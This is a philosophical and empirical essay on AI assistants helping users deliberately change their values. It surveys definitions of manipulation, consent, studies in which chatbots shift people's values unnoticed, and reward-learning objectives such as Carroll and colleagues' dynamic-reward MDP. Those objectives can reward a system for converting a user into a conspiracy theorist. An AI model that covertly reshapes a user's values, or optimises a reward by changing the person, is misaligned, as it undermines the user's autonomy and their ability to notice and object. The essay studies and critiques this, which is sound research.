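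### Three definitions of manipulation

Most people would call at least some of this manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the covert use of digital tools to sway someone's decisions "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". They count an influence as covert if the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become so. The lonely-evening reminders fit this definition well. But according to the encyclopedia, people also call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, even though these are hard to miss. For example, an assistant would be using guilt openly if it told the runner every morning that his children would grow up without a father.

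The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines manipulation in a way that doesn't depend on secrecy. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), he writes that an attempt to influence someone's choices is manipulative to the extent that it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to their capacity for reflection and deliberation". He left "sufficiently" vague on purpose. Without that word, the definition would also cover a friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice.

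This definition fits the guilt trip, but it has trouble with the runner's actual request. Pairing runs with a podcast does nothing for his deliberation, but he doesn't need more of it, because he didn't reason his way into disliking running and already accepts every argument in its favour. Sunstein partly acknowledges the problem in a footnote, where he allows that some judgements, such as an immediate attraction to a food or a person, are properly automatic. He leaves open whether it is manipulative to change them with pictures and associations. Enjoyment of running seems to belong with these judgements.

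Anne Barnhill, whom the encyclopedia quotes, defines manipulation as directly influencing what someone believes, wants or feels so that the person "falls short of ideals for belief, desire, or emotion" in a way that usually or probably doesn't serve their interests. The podcast isn't manipulative by this definition, because there is nothing faulty about liking to run. False praise does give the runner a faulty belief, but it might be good for him, in which case the definition may not count it as manipulation. Sunstein thinks that is a mistake. A salesman can manipulate someone into buying a car that they go on to enjoy.

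Suppose the runner writes, "Persuade me by any means that works." Under the first definition, his request doesn't make the influence open, because he still couldn't easily find out which techniques the assistant was using. Under Sunstein's definition, the later techniques can still be manipulative, because the runner has deliberated about the request but not about what follows. Under Barnhill's, whether the influence is manipulative depends on what the assistant gets him to believe and feel, and the runner has put no limits on that.

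Michael Klenk's account of manipulation may fit this request best. Klenk thinks that a manipulator influences people without caring whether the method shows them any reason to do what the manipulator wants. A user who asks for "any means that works" comes close to telling the assistant not to care about that. The account also avoids the question of whether software can intend anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different notifications and keeps whichever ones increase some behaviour. The algorithm would count as manipulative on Klenk's view even though nobody may have planned the guilt trips it sends. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein gave the rise of AI and algorithms as a reason to need a new definition of manipulation.

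### The argument from consent

The runner could accept that he is asking for manipulation and still say nothing is wrong with it. Sunstein (2016), in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, separates what manipulation is from what is wrong with it and when it is justified. His 2015 paper imagines an alcoholic who tells his wife to use any technique she can think of, including manipulation, to help him quit. Sunstein concludes that individual consent justifies manipulation. He cites T. M. Wilkinson, who wrote that manipulation a person has consented to in the right way is consistent with their autonomy and might even enhance it.

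Several other ideas suggest that a person's consent can make some means of changing their values acceptable. The definition of paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires that the helper act without the person's consent, so the alcoholic's wife, who has consent, is not being paternalistic. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) compares some manipulators to thieves, and taking something with the owner's consent is not theft. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, such as a right not to be misled, and people can usually waive their rights.

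Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, rejects Gibert's view and holds that manipulation is wrong by default. But Parmer also distinguishes exceptions, which outweigh the wrong, from exemptions, which remove it. Consent is plausibly an exemption. If so, the runner's argument doesn't depend on whether manipulation is wrong by default.

A person's request justifies hidden influence much more than telling them about it does. Sunstein says that a cinema chain couldn't make subliminal adverts acceptable by announcing them, and an assistant couldn't make hidden influence acceptable with a line in its terms of service. Sharing the person's goal isn't enough either. The encyclopedia imagines a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into sticking to her decision. He may be right to do this, but an honest way would have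 been better. The alcoholic's wife has a better defence because her husband asked her.

Consent seems to make a method acceptable when the request is limited. A runner could ask a friend to praise him after every run for a month, however slow he was, and the friend would not wrong him by doing so, because he knows the method, the purpose and the end date. If he agreed instead to "any means that works", he would know only the purpose.

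### Where consent runs out

One objection is that people can't consent to effects they can't foresee. The runner expects pep talks and doesn't foresee that the assistant might discover that he runs most when he feels ashamed of his body. One reply is that this standard is too strict. Patients consent to surgery without understanding most of what could go wrong, and on Paul's account nobody can foresee what parenthood will be like, yet people are still free to choose it.

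A patient can consent to surgery without knowing whether he will have complications, because the surgeon can list the common ones and how often they happen. A system that searches for whatever will change a particular user's values can't provide such a list, because the method doesn't exist until the search finds it. The user would be consenting without knowing the range of possible outcomes. The assistant could inform him a little better by naming the kinds of technique it might use and asking which he would accept.

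A worse problem is that the change may take away the user's ability to withdraw. Suppose the assistant succeeds too well, and by autumn he is running on an injured ankle and says he has never been happier. He is still free to stop, but he no longer wants to. Ulysses didn't have this problem, because he expected to want to be untied once the ship had passed the Sirens, and his crew could see when it had.

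Every successful change of values removes the wish to go back. A woman who has learned to love Brahms doesn't want to find him boring again, and nobody thinks her music teacher trapped her. She can still hear a bad performance, take a month off, or listen to a friend who thinks Brahms is pompous. The runner, too, should still be able to take seriously the thought that he should stop. He can protect this ability in advance by setting an end date for the influence, or by asking his wife to tell him if he seems worse. His wife is a better judge than the assistant, which would be checking its own work.

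He asked for a taste for running, but the influence may also spread to values he never mentioned. If praise for discipline gets him running, he may become less patient with his teenage son, who sleeps until noon. He may also start to care more about the assistant's opinion than about his wife's.

Ordinary activities such as running can also change people in ways they didn't agree to. Many people who join a running club become bores about it, and nobody asks for their consent to each side effect. But a man who joins a club can see where his new impatience comes from, and his family can tease him about it. If the influence were hidden, neither he nor they would know what caused the change. Openness therefore partly makes up for the limits of prior consent, because it lets him object to effects as they appear.

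These objections leave room for some secrecy. The runner can agree not to know when the assistant will influence him, while still limiting how it does so. For example, he could let it choose when to bring up running, rule out shame and false praise, and ask for a monthly record of what it did. Sunstein writes that a justified sense of betrayal afterwards is often the mark of manipulation. If the runner feels betrayed when he reads the record, even after coming to love running, something has gone wrong. If he doesn't mind what he reads, that proves little, because the influence may have made him easy-going about it.

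### Ammann on legitimate value change

Nora Ammann's account in *The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of online essays, centres on the ability to object and change course (Ammann, 2023). She calls a change of values legitimate or illegitimate according to how it came about, regardless of whether the new values are good. She borrows the term "legitimate" from political philosophy, where a government can be legitimate and still pass bad laws.

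Her three examples all end with someone loving jazz. Daniel suspects jazz has something he can't yet hear, so he spends weeks listening to it and going to concerts until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no view on jazz, but a recommendation system keeps showing them videos about it, and a few weeks later they are obsessed.

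Since all three have the same new value, the difference must be in how they came to have it. Ammann looks at how far the person directed the change and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped going to concerts at any time. Elsa may have chosen freely to attend her first meeting, but the cult's methods then wore down her ability to leave. Finley is somewhere in between, since nobody coerced them, but they never set out to love jazz and the company wanted to keep them watching.

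This supports the view that the music student differs from the cult recruit because she can quit, which is one answer to the problem Callard's account left open. It also explains why most of the runner's six methods seem acceptable. He can stop reading, arguing or practising whenever he likes, and hidden influence is the only method he can't control.

Ammann presents the account as a starting point, and it has gaps. One reader suggested that some good changes may be like crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous. For instance, a person might reasonably commit to a month-long silent retreat knowing that they will want to leave on the third day. Ammann saw the appeal of this but was wary of relying on what a wiser version of someone would accept, because there may be several such versions and nobody can ask them. She accepts that her standard will sometimes forbid good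 changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful with no way for them to back out.

A bigger gap for an assistant is that the account starts with the process and covers little about where the wish to change came from. The woman whose family bars her from working could direct every step of losing her ambition and be free to stop at any point, and the change would look legitimate even though she began it because of the ban. Ammann's test is good for judging methods, but it can't replace the questions about narrow options.

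### Why AI raises the stakes

Ammann argues that AI design has to avoid two failures, causing illegitimate changes to people's values and preventing legitimate ones. For the first, she draws on work by Moritz Hardt and colleagues on "performative power", a measure of how much a firm can change people's behaviour through an algorithmic system. A system that predicts what people want can become more accurate by learning more about them or by making them easier to predict, even if nobody intends the latter. In her example, an assistant gets better at guessing someone's dinner order by narrowing their tastes until they always ask for a burger and fries.

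A reader who works on recommendation systems thought Ammann had overstated the case. The reader wrote that most such systems only pick the item someone is most likely to click on next, and that clickbait can make people less predictable later, so any narrowing is a side effect. The worry is more serious for systems that learn to maximise engagement over months, because they can increase engagement by changing the user. Ammann largely agreed, and said that the pressure towards predictability came from the business as well as the algorithm. An assistant that helps the same person every day is more like these long-term systems than a video feed is, and experiments have found that conversation with AI systems can change people's opinions.

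She also worries about changes that never happen. She takes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen the idea of value collapse, in which an explicit measure of something people care about narrows their attention to whatever it measures. Students who chase grades, for example, may stop noticing whether they are curious. This could easily happen to the runner. He wants to enjoy his mornings, which is hard to measure, so the assistant tracks his weekly distance instead. By winter he may love seeing the number rise and still dislike running. The tracking is open and he could stop at any time, but he might not notice that he got something other than what he asked for. The assistant would help more by occasionally asking which runs he enjoyed than by improving its chart of his distance.

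### Pascal's method

Planned practice looked harmless for the runner, but it is more controversial when the aim is belief. In the *Pensées* (1670), Pascal imagines a man who accepts that he ought to bet on God but can't believe. Pascal tells him to stop looking for proofs and do what other converts began by doing, such as taking holy water and having masses said. Pascal says that belief will follow naturally, and that the practice will also *abêtir* him, a French verb that translators have softened to "make you more docile" but that is close to "make you stupid". The man replies that this is what he fears, and Pascal asks what he has to lose.

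Nothing is hidden from the man, he can stop whenever he likes, and he chooses the practice after a long argument. The practice therefore passes Ammann's test and isn't manipulation by Susser and colleagues' definition. Garber's objection still applies, because the holy water would work equally well if there were no God. A taste for running can't be false in the way a belief in God can, so if practice makes the runner enjoy his mornings, it hardly matters that the enjoyment came from repetition.

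Pascal defends religious practice as a way to acquire belief by arguing that it only weakens the passions that stop an unbeliever from believing. On this view, practice removes an obstacle, as a few weeks without sugar might let someone taste fruit properly. That could be true, but a believer in any religion or cult could say the same. An unbeliever can use Pascal's method to learn what prayer and worship are like, and perhaps come to love them, but her assistant should not present any resulting conviction as a discovery that the practice helped her make.

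### Whether a value from a pill is one's own

If repetition can produce a value that is really the runner's, a drug might too. The psychiatrist Peter Kramer started a long argument about this with *Listening to Prozac* (1993). He described a patient, Tess, whose depression lifted on the drug and who also became more confident and sociable than she had ever been. Some months after she stopped, she told him that she wasn't herself. Kramer was struck that she saw her medicated self as her true self, though she had been that way for only a small part of her life.

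In *The Tyranny of Happiness* (1998), the bioethicist Carl Elliott wrote that it would worry him if Prozac gave him a better personality, simply because it wouldn't be his. He also imagined an accountant in an Illinois suburb who looks at his house and his lawnmower and wonders whether this is all there is. A drug might cheer him up, but if his doubts about his life are justified, it would also take away his reason to change it.

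David DeGrazia replied in *Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation* (2000) that people partly make themselves who they are. Someone who thinks carefully about what sort of person to be and takes a drug to become more outgoing is carrying out a project of her own. DeGrazia's view explains why Tess's new confidence could be hers. Elliott's first complaint would also apply to much of education and therapy, which give people traits they didn't have before.

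The accountant's case is a stronger objection, and it doesn't depend on drugs. If a pill made the runner enjoy every run equally, even on an icy morning or with a sprained ankle, he might endorse the result, but he could no longer learn anything about a run from how much he enjoyed it. Months of practice would more likely leave him with favourite routes and bad days. A pill that only reduced his dread enough for him to find out what he liked would be much closer to practice than to the first pill.

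The manager who wants to stop feeling guilty has more reason to worry about this than the runner. Guilt that follows every hard decision, fair or not, is of little use, and losing some of it could improve the manager's judgement. But a method that removed all of it, whether a drug or an assistant that answered each confession with reassurance, would also remove the feeling that helps the manager notice when someone has been treated badly.

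## What is known about deliberate value change and AI influence

The runner has to rely on slower methods because no pill can make him love running, and only experiments can show whether those methods work. Psychologists have mostly run such experiments on personality traits, which are easier to measure than values. They usually study the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience, and neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious or low.

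### Choosing a new personality

In surveys that Hudson and colleagues (2018) cite, about 85 to 95 per cent of participants wanted to change their personality traits. In *Volitional personality trait change*, Hudson and Fraley (2015) tested whether wanting to change affects how people's traits develop.

*You can change your personality at will* (Jarrett, 2015) describes an experiment, the first of two, in which 135 undergraduates said which traits they wanted to change and then retook a personality test over 16 weeks. Students who wanted to become more extraverted, for example, tended to move further in that direction than the others. Half the students also got a weekly prompt to list three ways to bring about the change. They changed less than the rest, probably because their plans were vague, such as "be more sociable".

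The second experiment, with 151 students, used a better prompt that called for specific steps, such as phoning a particular friend to suggest lunch, and for plans of the form "if I'm in situation X, then I will do Y". Students who made such plans changed more than those who didn't, but all the changes were very modest.

Hudson and Fraley could assign the prompts at random, but they couldn't randomly assign which students wanted to change. Their results are therefore better evidence that specific plans help than that wanting to change causes change. A student who is already making new friends may be more likely to say that she wants to be outgoing. Jarrett adds that students' wish to change faded as their traits moved. We would expect this if they had succeeded, but a student who had only talked herself into feeling more outgoing would give the same answers.

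In a 2018 paper by Hudson and colleagues, people who completed challenges designed to change a trait tended to change as they wanted, however hard the challenges were. But according to The Psychologist, those who accepted challenges and didn't complete them tended to change in the opposite direction. Perhaps failing discouraged them, or perhaps a bad academic term caused both the failure and the change. Either way, an assistant should hesitate before giving the runner a plan he probably won't keep.

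The largest trial, reported by Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021) in *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*, recruited 1,523 people for three months of coaching through a phone app. Each person chose a trait to raise or lower and exchanged messages twice a day with a chatbot that set small tasks and gave feedback. *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention promote personality change?* reports that the most common goals were less negative emotion, more conscientiousness and more extraversion, each chosen by about a quarter of participants.

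People who received the coaching reported more change than a control group that waited a month for it. Those who wanted to raise a trait reported an increase of d = 0.52, and those who wanted to lower one reported a decrease of d = 0.58. (Cohen's d is a difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.) The changes were still there three months after the coaching ended.

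Because the control group waited only a month, the trial has no comparison between groups for the later months. The results also concern broad traits, and *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, which uses data from the same trial, points out that they don't show whether the narrower traits within each one changed in the same way.

Stieger and colleagues did more than most to check people's self-reports, by also asking their friends, relatives and partners. These observers noticed a smaller change in people trying to raise a trait (d = 0.35), and their ratings showed no significant change in people trying to lower one. Many of those trying to lower a trait wanted to feel less anxious or unhappy, so their friends may have been unable to see the improvement. Or only their descriptions of themselves may have changed. The woman who wants to stop longing for a career and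 the manager who wants to stop feeling guilty are also trying to lower something, so a trial of their requests would leave the same uncertainty about whether they had changed or only described themselves differently.

Helping someone change one trait could affect others. *Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention* tested an app combined with remote coaching on people with multiple sclerosis and healthy older adults. Conscientiousness rose, but neuroticism, depression and anxiety didn't change detectably. This is mildly reassuring, but only 44 people finished the trial, and the researchers didn't ask about side effects such as becoming less patient with family.

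### Why values are harder to study

A person can want to be less anxious without changing their view of what matters, but people rarely want to lose their values. Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022) point out in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* that people tend to be satisfied with their values, which describe what they already consider desirable. The lawyer is unusual because she judges one of her values, status, by others that she holds more firmly.

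Most experiments in this field use Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. Self-enhancement (power and achievement) lies opposite self-transcendence (concern for other people and for nature). Openness to change lies opposite conservation (tradition, conformity and security). Schwartz also groups self-enhancement and openness to change as values with a personal focus, and the other two as values with a social focus.

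Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 experiments, mostly with university students, that tried to change how important people considered some value. The experiments showed that such changes are possible, with generally small to medium effects. The reviewers call the changes "voluntary", but they mean that an intervention produced them. The researchers who ran the experiments chose the values, and in 14 experiments they tried to increase only self-transcendence.

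The review also distinguishes temporary change from lasting change. A film can bring pleasure to mind and lead people who don't usually care much about pleasure to rate it as more important for an hour. For a change to last, people must build the value into how they see everyday events, which usually takes repeated experience. Russo and colleagues list only two experiments that measured values weeks or months later, so most of the 25 can't show which kind of change they produced.

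In one of the longer studies, half an hour of exercises led students to rate benevolence as more important. Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014), in *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, ran three experiments with 142 undergraduates. Some did exercises about the importance of helping others, while a control group did exercises about how flexible personality is. The exercises combined self-persuasion, consistency maintenance and priming, which means bringing an idea to mind so that it affects later responses. Benevolence ratings rose in the first group in both the United States and Israel, where those students were also more willing to volunteer. In the third experiment, the increase lasted at least four weeks.

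These students didn't ask to become more benevolent. Kemmerly and Jayawickreme came closer to studying a requested value change by letting 179 people choose to work on either compassion or conscientiousness. For five weeks, participants made if-then plans and reviewed their progress every three days. Both groups reported an increase in the trait they had chosen. The study had no randomised control group, and Kemmerly and Jayawickreme accept that participants may have reported what they expected or what they thought the researchers wanted. It gives the lawyer limited reason for hope.

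### Language models as coaches

Trials with language models have tested something close to the runner's request, but not the request itself. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026), 543 people each set a personally meaningful goal with one of five chatbots. Guidance and feedback from the chatbot led to better goals and plans, but people were no more committed to their goals and no more likely to say they would act on them. This suggests that an assistant can more easily help someone turn a goal like "be more sociable" into a specific plan, such as inviting a friend to lunch, than make them care more about the goal.

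*Bloom* (2025) describes an exercise coach that used a language model to write plans and hold supportive conversations. People with the language model got better and more personal plans. In interviews, however, the conversations seemed to motivate people more than the tailoring did, especially people new to exercise. The study also looked at beliefs about the benefits of exercise. The runner already believes in those benefits, so a coach that worked on this belief would only reinforce it.

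The wider evidence on AI coaching for health is mixed. The review *Artificial Intelligence as a Personal Coach* finds the most consistent benefits in short-term behaviour change. An AI coach could probably help the runner run more often this month, but he already runs three times a week, and his complaint was that he dislikes it.

### A chatbot that gives no advice

An assistant could also shift values that nobody asked it to change. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested this with 200 US adults. Each participant read three real dilemmas from Reddit and wrote advice to each poster. In all three, someone's own interests conflicted with their ties to other people. For example, one poster was deciding whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay in the one he and his partner preferred.

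Participants dealt with the first and third dilemmas without AI. For the second, 150 of them talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, 50 with each. The researchers gave all three chatbots the same instructions to act as a thinking partner and never recommend anything. The instructions named no values. The other 50 participants, the control group, read a fixed text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. The researchers built this text from the output of the same three models, so the control group also read AI-written material but couldn't reply to it.

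After writing each piece of advice, participants read a different set of 19 short descriptions of people and rated how much each one resembled them, from 1 to 6. Because some people give high ratings to everything, the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their scores. They then averaged the scores for personal values and subtracted the average for social values, so a positive result means that someone puts more weight on personal values.

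Every group leaned towards social values before the conversation, but the three chatbot groups leaned towards personal values afterwards. Compared with the control group, the ChatGPT group moved by 0.43 points (d = 0.51), the Claude group by 0.38 (d = 0.46) and the Gemini group by 0.31 (d = 0.37). These effects are about as large as those in experiments designed to change particular values.

Nearly all of the shift came from self-enhancement. Participants gave more importance to values such as achievement and power, but didn't report caring much less about others. This is a small worry for the lawyer, because talking over her career with an assistant that carefully avoided taking sides might lead her to rate status more highly, at least for a while.

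By the third dilemma, the chatbot groups no longer differed reliably from the control group. Their scores had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the control group's score had risen by 0.11, which accounts for roughly a third of the narrowing gap. The shift had mostly disappeared, but the comparison with the control group slightly overstates how much.

A brief shift can still matter if someone makes a decision while it lasts. The lawyer might talk to an assistant after dinner and send her resignation, or decide not to, before going to bed. The shift could also mislead the assistant about her values, since her answers at the end of a conversation would partly reflect it. Rahman and colleagues suggest asking people about their values before the conversation, or waiting a while and asking again.

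The conversations took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than reading the text, so the study can't separate the effect of talking to a chatbot from the effect of thinking for longer. Participants were also advising strangers. People might hold on to their values more firmly when the decision is their own, or they might talk for longer and change them more.

### Why the ratings did not reveal the shift

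After the second dilemma, participants rated the AI on seven measures, including the quality of its responses, how likeable and intelligent it seemed, and how much they trusted it. All three chatbots scored above the midpoint on every measure, with no reliable differences between them. Together, the seven ratings accounted for only 7.5 per cent of the variation in how much people's values changed, an amount that could easily be due to chance. The group that read the fixed text liked the AI about as much, although the text had changed their values much less.

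This is less surprising than it sounds, because the questions were about the chatbot, not the shift in participants' priorities. To notice that shift, participants would have had to compare their priorities with the ones they would have reported after a different conversation, or none. The chatbots also gave them little to object to, since it is easier to reject a recommendation than to notice that more of a conversation was about the salary than the partner. Participants learned only at the end that the study was about changes in their values.

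The influence was detectable in what people wrote. Their advice was more similar to their own chatbot's messages than to those the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. They rarely copied whole phrases. Advice from different people didn't become more alike, so someone comparing only the finished advice could have concluded that the chatbots had no common effect.

With 150 people in the chatbot groups, the study could have missed a modest link between liking a chatbot and being influenced by it. Even so, a company shouldn't treat good ratings as evidence that its assistant doesn't change people's values. This problem is more basic than that of later approval, where a changed person endorses the change. These participants were rating a helpful conversation and had no particular reason to think anything had changed.

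### Five minutes of persuasion

The effects of deliberate persuasion seem to last longer. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. The acts included a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler and a manager promoting a relative who was bad at her job. After rating each act, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot had instructions to change their minds. For the other four, it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

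The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. Among the 47 people who also answered two weeks later, ratings it tried to lower fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0, then to 6.8 at the follow-up. Ratings it tried to raise went from 3.2 to 4.4, then to 4.7, though only 26 people had given any rating below 5. Ratings hardly changed after the neutral chats.

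One possible explanation is regression to the mean. People who give an unusually high or low rating once tend to give a more average one the next time, whatever happens in between. Since the chatbot always pushed towards the middle, this drift would look like persuasion. The neutral chats can't rule this out on their own, because their average rating was already close to 5, so upward and downward drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses did rule it out.

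They also conclude that participants didn't notice the persuasion, because people found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. But people can like a chatbot and still know that it is trying to change their mind. Asking participants directly what the chatbot had been trying to do would have been a better test.

The two experiments measured different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the effects of persuasion last while those of neutral conversation fade. Teng and colleagues asked about the same eight acts each time, so participants could remember an earlier answer and repeat it. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and new descriptions each time, so participants could rely less on memory. Someone can also decide that hitting a pupil is worse than they thought without changing their general priorities. If these judgements change so easily, they are a problematic basis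 for training AI systems.

### Which values win in a long conversation

Helping the unbeliever or the lawyer would take months of conversation, so the assistant's own leanings could matter more than in a five-minute chat. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) studied such leanings in ten-turn conversations between two language models, one of which played the user. Its results therefore concern the values an assistant expresses and can't show what happens to a person's values.

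The researchers tested three open models, Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each conversation involved a conflict between two values, either self-direction and security or universalism (concern for all people and nature) and power. They steered the assistant towards one value with written instructions or by altering the model's internal activity while it wrote. A simulated user argued for the same value or the opposing one. A probe, a simple program trained to recognise values in a model's internal activity, scored each reply.

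When neither side pushed for a value, all three models favoured self-direction over security and universalism over power. When only the user pushed for a value, the assistant tended to follow. When the user and the assistant pushed in opposite directions, the value the model already favoured prevailed in 39 of 48 comparisons, regardless of which side argued for it.

Scores shifted a good deal within conversations, which the averages hid. In one set of conversations, Qwen was instructed to favour self-direction while the user argued for security. It scored 2.1 towards self-direction in its first reply, but only between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second reply on. By the end, other assistants with written instructions had also drifted back to the value they favoured, though they still wrote fluently. Altering the models' internal activity kept the chosen value steadier, but in some directions it made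 them repeat themselves until the text was useless.

Suppose the unbeliever asks an assistant to support her religious practice and raise its doubts only in a monthly review. It might do so at first, but some weeks later praise her independence of mind in every reply. She could easily mistake the change for a considered response to something she had written. The experiment didn't test religious requests, and newer models may follow instructions more consistently. But anyone checking whether an assistant can help with such a request should read the later replies as well as the first.

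These results also raise a doubt about how Rahman and colleagues explain their shift. They suggest that commercial chatbots reflect the values of rich Western societies, which give more weight to autonomy and personal achievement, and that users shift towards those values. In the study by Liscio and colleagues, the models' answers did favour autonomy, but they also favoured universalism over power, while Rahman's participants moved towards self-enhancement. The two studies used different models, so this isn't a contradiction. Still, people may not simply absorb the values that an assistant expresses. Spending ten minutes listing what a stranger could gain from a better job might make anyone feel more ambitious, whatever values the chatbot expresses.

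### A changed value or a changed answer

Nearly all of these experiments measure values and traits by asking people about themselves. People's answers can change while their values stay the same, and can also miss a real change. A recent conversation may have brought one consideration to mind. People may repeat what they said last time, or say what they think five weeks of effort should have achieved. They may also start judging themselves by a new standard. For example, someone who has spent a month trying to be compassionate may notice every failure and give herself a lower score, even though she has become kinder.

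One way to test whether a change is real is to measure something the intervention didn't target. Teng and colleagues also asked how severely each person in the scenarios deserved to be punished. If participants had really come to see an act as less wrong, they might also have wanted a lighter punishment, but attempts to make them more lenient did not significantly change the punishments they chose. The researchers argue that judging an act and deciding on a punishment are separate processes, which may be right. Arieli and colleagues found that their students were more willing to volunteer. This is better evidence because it goes beyond the original question, though agreeing to volunteer is easier than doing it.

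Another gap is that these studies largely leave out people who chose to change their values. In the personality trials, people chose their goals, but the goals were mostly traits such as conscientiousness. In the value experiments, the researchers chose the direction, and in the chatbot experiments, participants didn't know anyone was measuring a change in their values. Results from people who never asked to change may not carry over to people who did. The lawyer might change more easily than a student in an experiment because she would keep working at it, or less easily because she has spent twenty years caring about status.

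A better trial would recruit people like her and randomly assign them to an assistant that helped with the change or to one that helped with something else. Participants would first write down which values they wanted to keep. A year later, the researchers would ask participants' partners and colleagues what had changed, and look at choices that involved a sacrifice, such as turning down a promotion to keep an evening class. Some participants would probably decide halfway through that they had been right about status all along, so the researchers would have to decide in advance whether to count them as failures.

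## What an assistant built on fixed preferences does with the request

Training an assistant requires scoring its responses, so if a user's preferences can change, developers have to decide in advance whether the earlier or later ones count. Most training methods avoid this decision by assuming that preferences never change.

### Reward functions

Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from a score. They usually describe the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts. The states are the situations that can come up, and the actions are what the system can do in them. A transition function gives the probability of each next state. A reward function, R(s, a, s′), assigns a number to the step from state s to state s′ through action a. Training aims to find the policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest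 expected total reward.

A chess program could be trained with a reward of 1 for a win. Nobody has a rule like that for helping people, so developers usually show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to their choices. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* that the common versions of this method fix the training signal when the developers collect the data. The assistant then keeps following the preferences recorded at that time, even as its users change.

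An ordinary MDP has one reward function that never changes, but the runner is asking the assistant to change the function used to score its work.

Carroll and colleagues dropped the assumption by defining a dynamic reward MDP, or DR-MDP. It adds a set of possible conditions of the person, each written as θ (theta), and gives each θ its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). A person's θ includes everything that affects how they rate things, including their beliefs, moods and preferences. The transition function now gives the probability of each next state and θ together, so an action can change the person as well as the world.

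When a person could have several reward functions, the best policy may depend on which one is used. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now gives −100 to seeing them and 10 to being left alone. As a conspiracy theorist, he would give 100 to seeing them and −100 to being left alone, so no policy is best under both of his reward functions.

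The paper defines a policy as influencing someone if their θ is likely to develop differently than it would if the system did nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person. This definition includes side effects, so it applies even to a system whose training had nothing to do with changing Bob.

### Eight ways to choose the judge

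The obvious remedy is to choose which reward function counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing so, partly with a second example adapted from Parfit. In that example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. An assistant could push him into writing, but he would hate being a poet once he became one.

| Objective | Which self judges | What it rewards | How it fails |
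|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The self at each moment | Satisfaction as it happens | Converting Bob pays, because the converted Bob gives high scores |
| Final | The self at the end | Approval in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays at once |
| Initial | The self at the start | Whatever the person wanted at the outset | It can lock people in, or make Derek a poet and keep him one |
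| Natural shifts | The selves the person would have had without the system | What those selves want | It gives up on helping people change beyond that, and still pushes Derek |
| Constrained real-time | The self at each moment | Satisfaction, using only policies that leave the person's development alone | It rules out welcome changes too, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic | The self at each moment | The next step only | Clickbait still pays, and so does pushing Derek |
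| Privileged | One self that the designers consider correct | Whatever that self wants | The designers have to choose, and choosing ambitious Derek makes him miserable |
| ParetoUD | Every self | Policies that no self rates below inaction | Often only inaction qualifies, as it does for Bob and Derek |

The real-time objective is probably the most intuitively appealing, because each self judges the moments it lives through. But over three steps, converting Bob scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone scores 30. The objective can even favour something that every self opposes. Suppose someone's present self gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, and the self that results from the influence gives 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. Both selves would rather be left alone, but influence earns 20 a step once it has worked and inaction earns only 5, so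 over a long enough period the objective favours influence. As with the effusive teacher the lawyer might become, the result depends on treating two selves' numbers as if they were on one scale.

The final objective leads to a stranger policy for Derek, in which the assistant keeps him writing poetry until the last step and then lets him stop. When he stops, he again becomes the man who admired poets, and that man looks back on all those miserable evenings and rates them highly.

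ParetoUD is one of the paper's own proposals. A policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) if every reward function scores it at least as high as inaction. Pareto efficiency then rules out a policy if another qualifying policy would be better for one self and no worse for the others. The standard does allow some influence. In the paper's example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every version of Taylor thinks being stuck is the worst outcome, so the assistant may encourage either career. *Constructive Alignment* claims that inaction always satisfies the whole standard, but Taylor's case is a counterexample, since both careers beat inaction for every self. Its broader complaint that the standard would often recommend doing nothing is fair, and Carroll and colleagues make it themselves.

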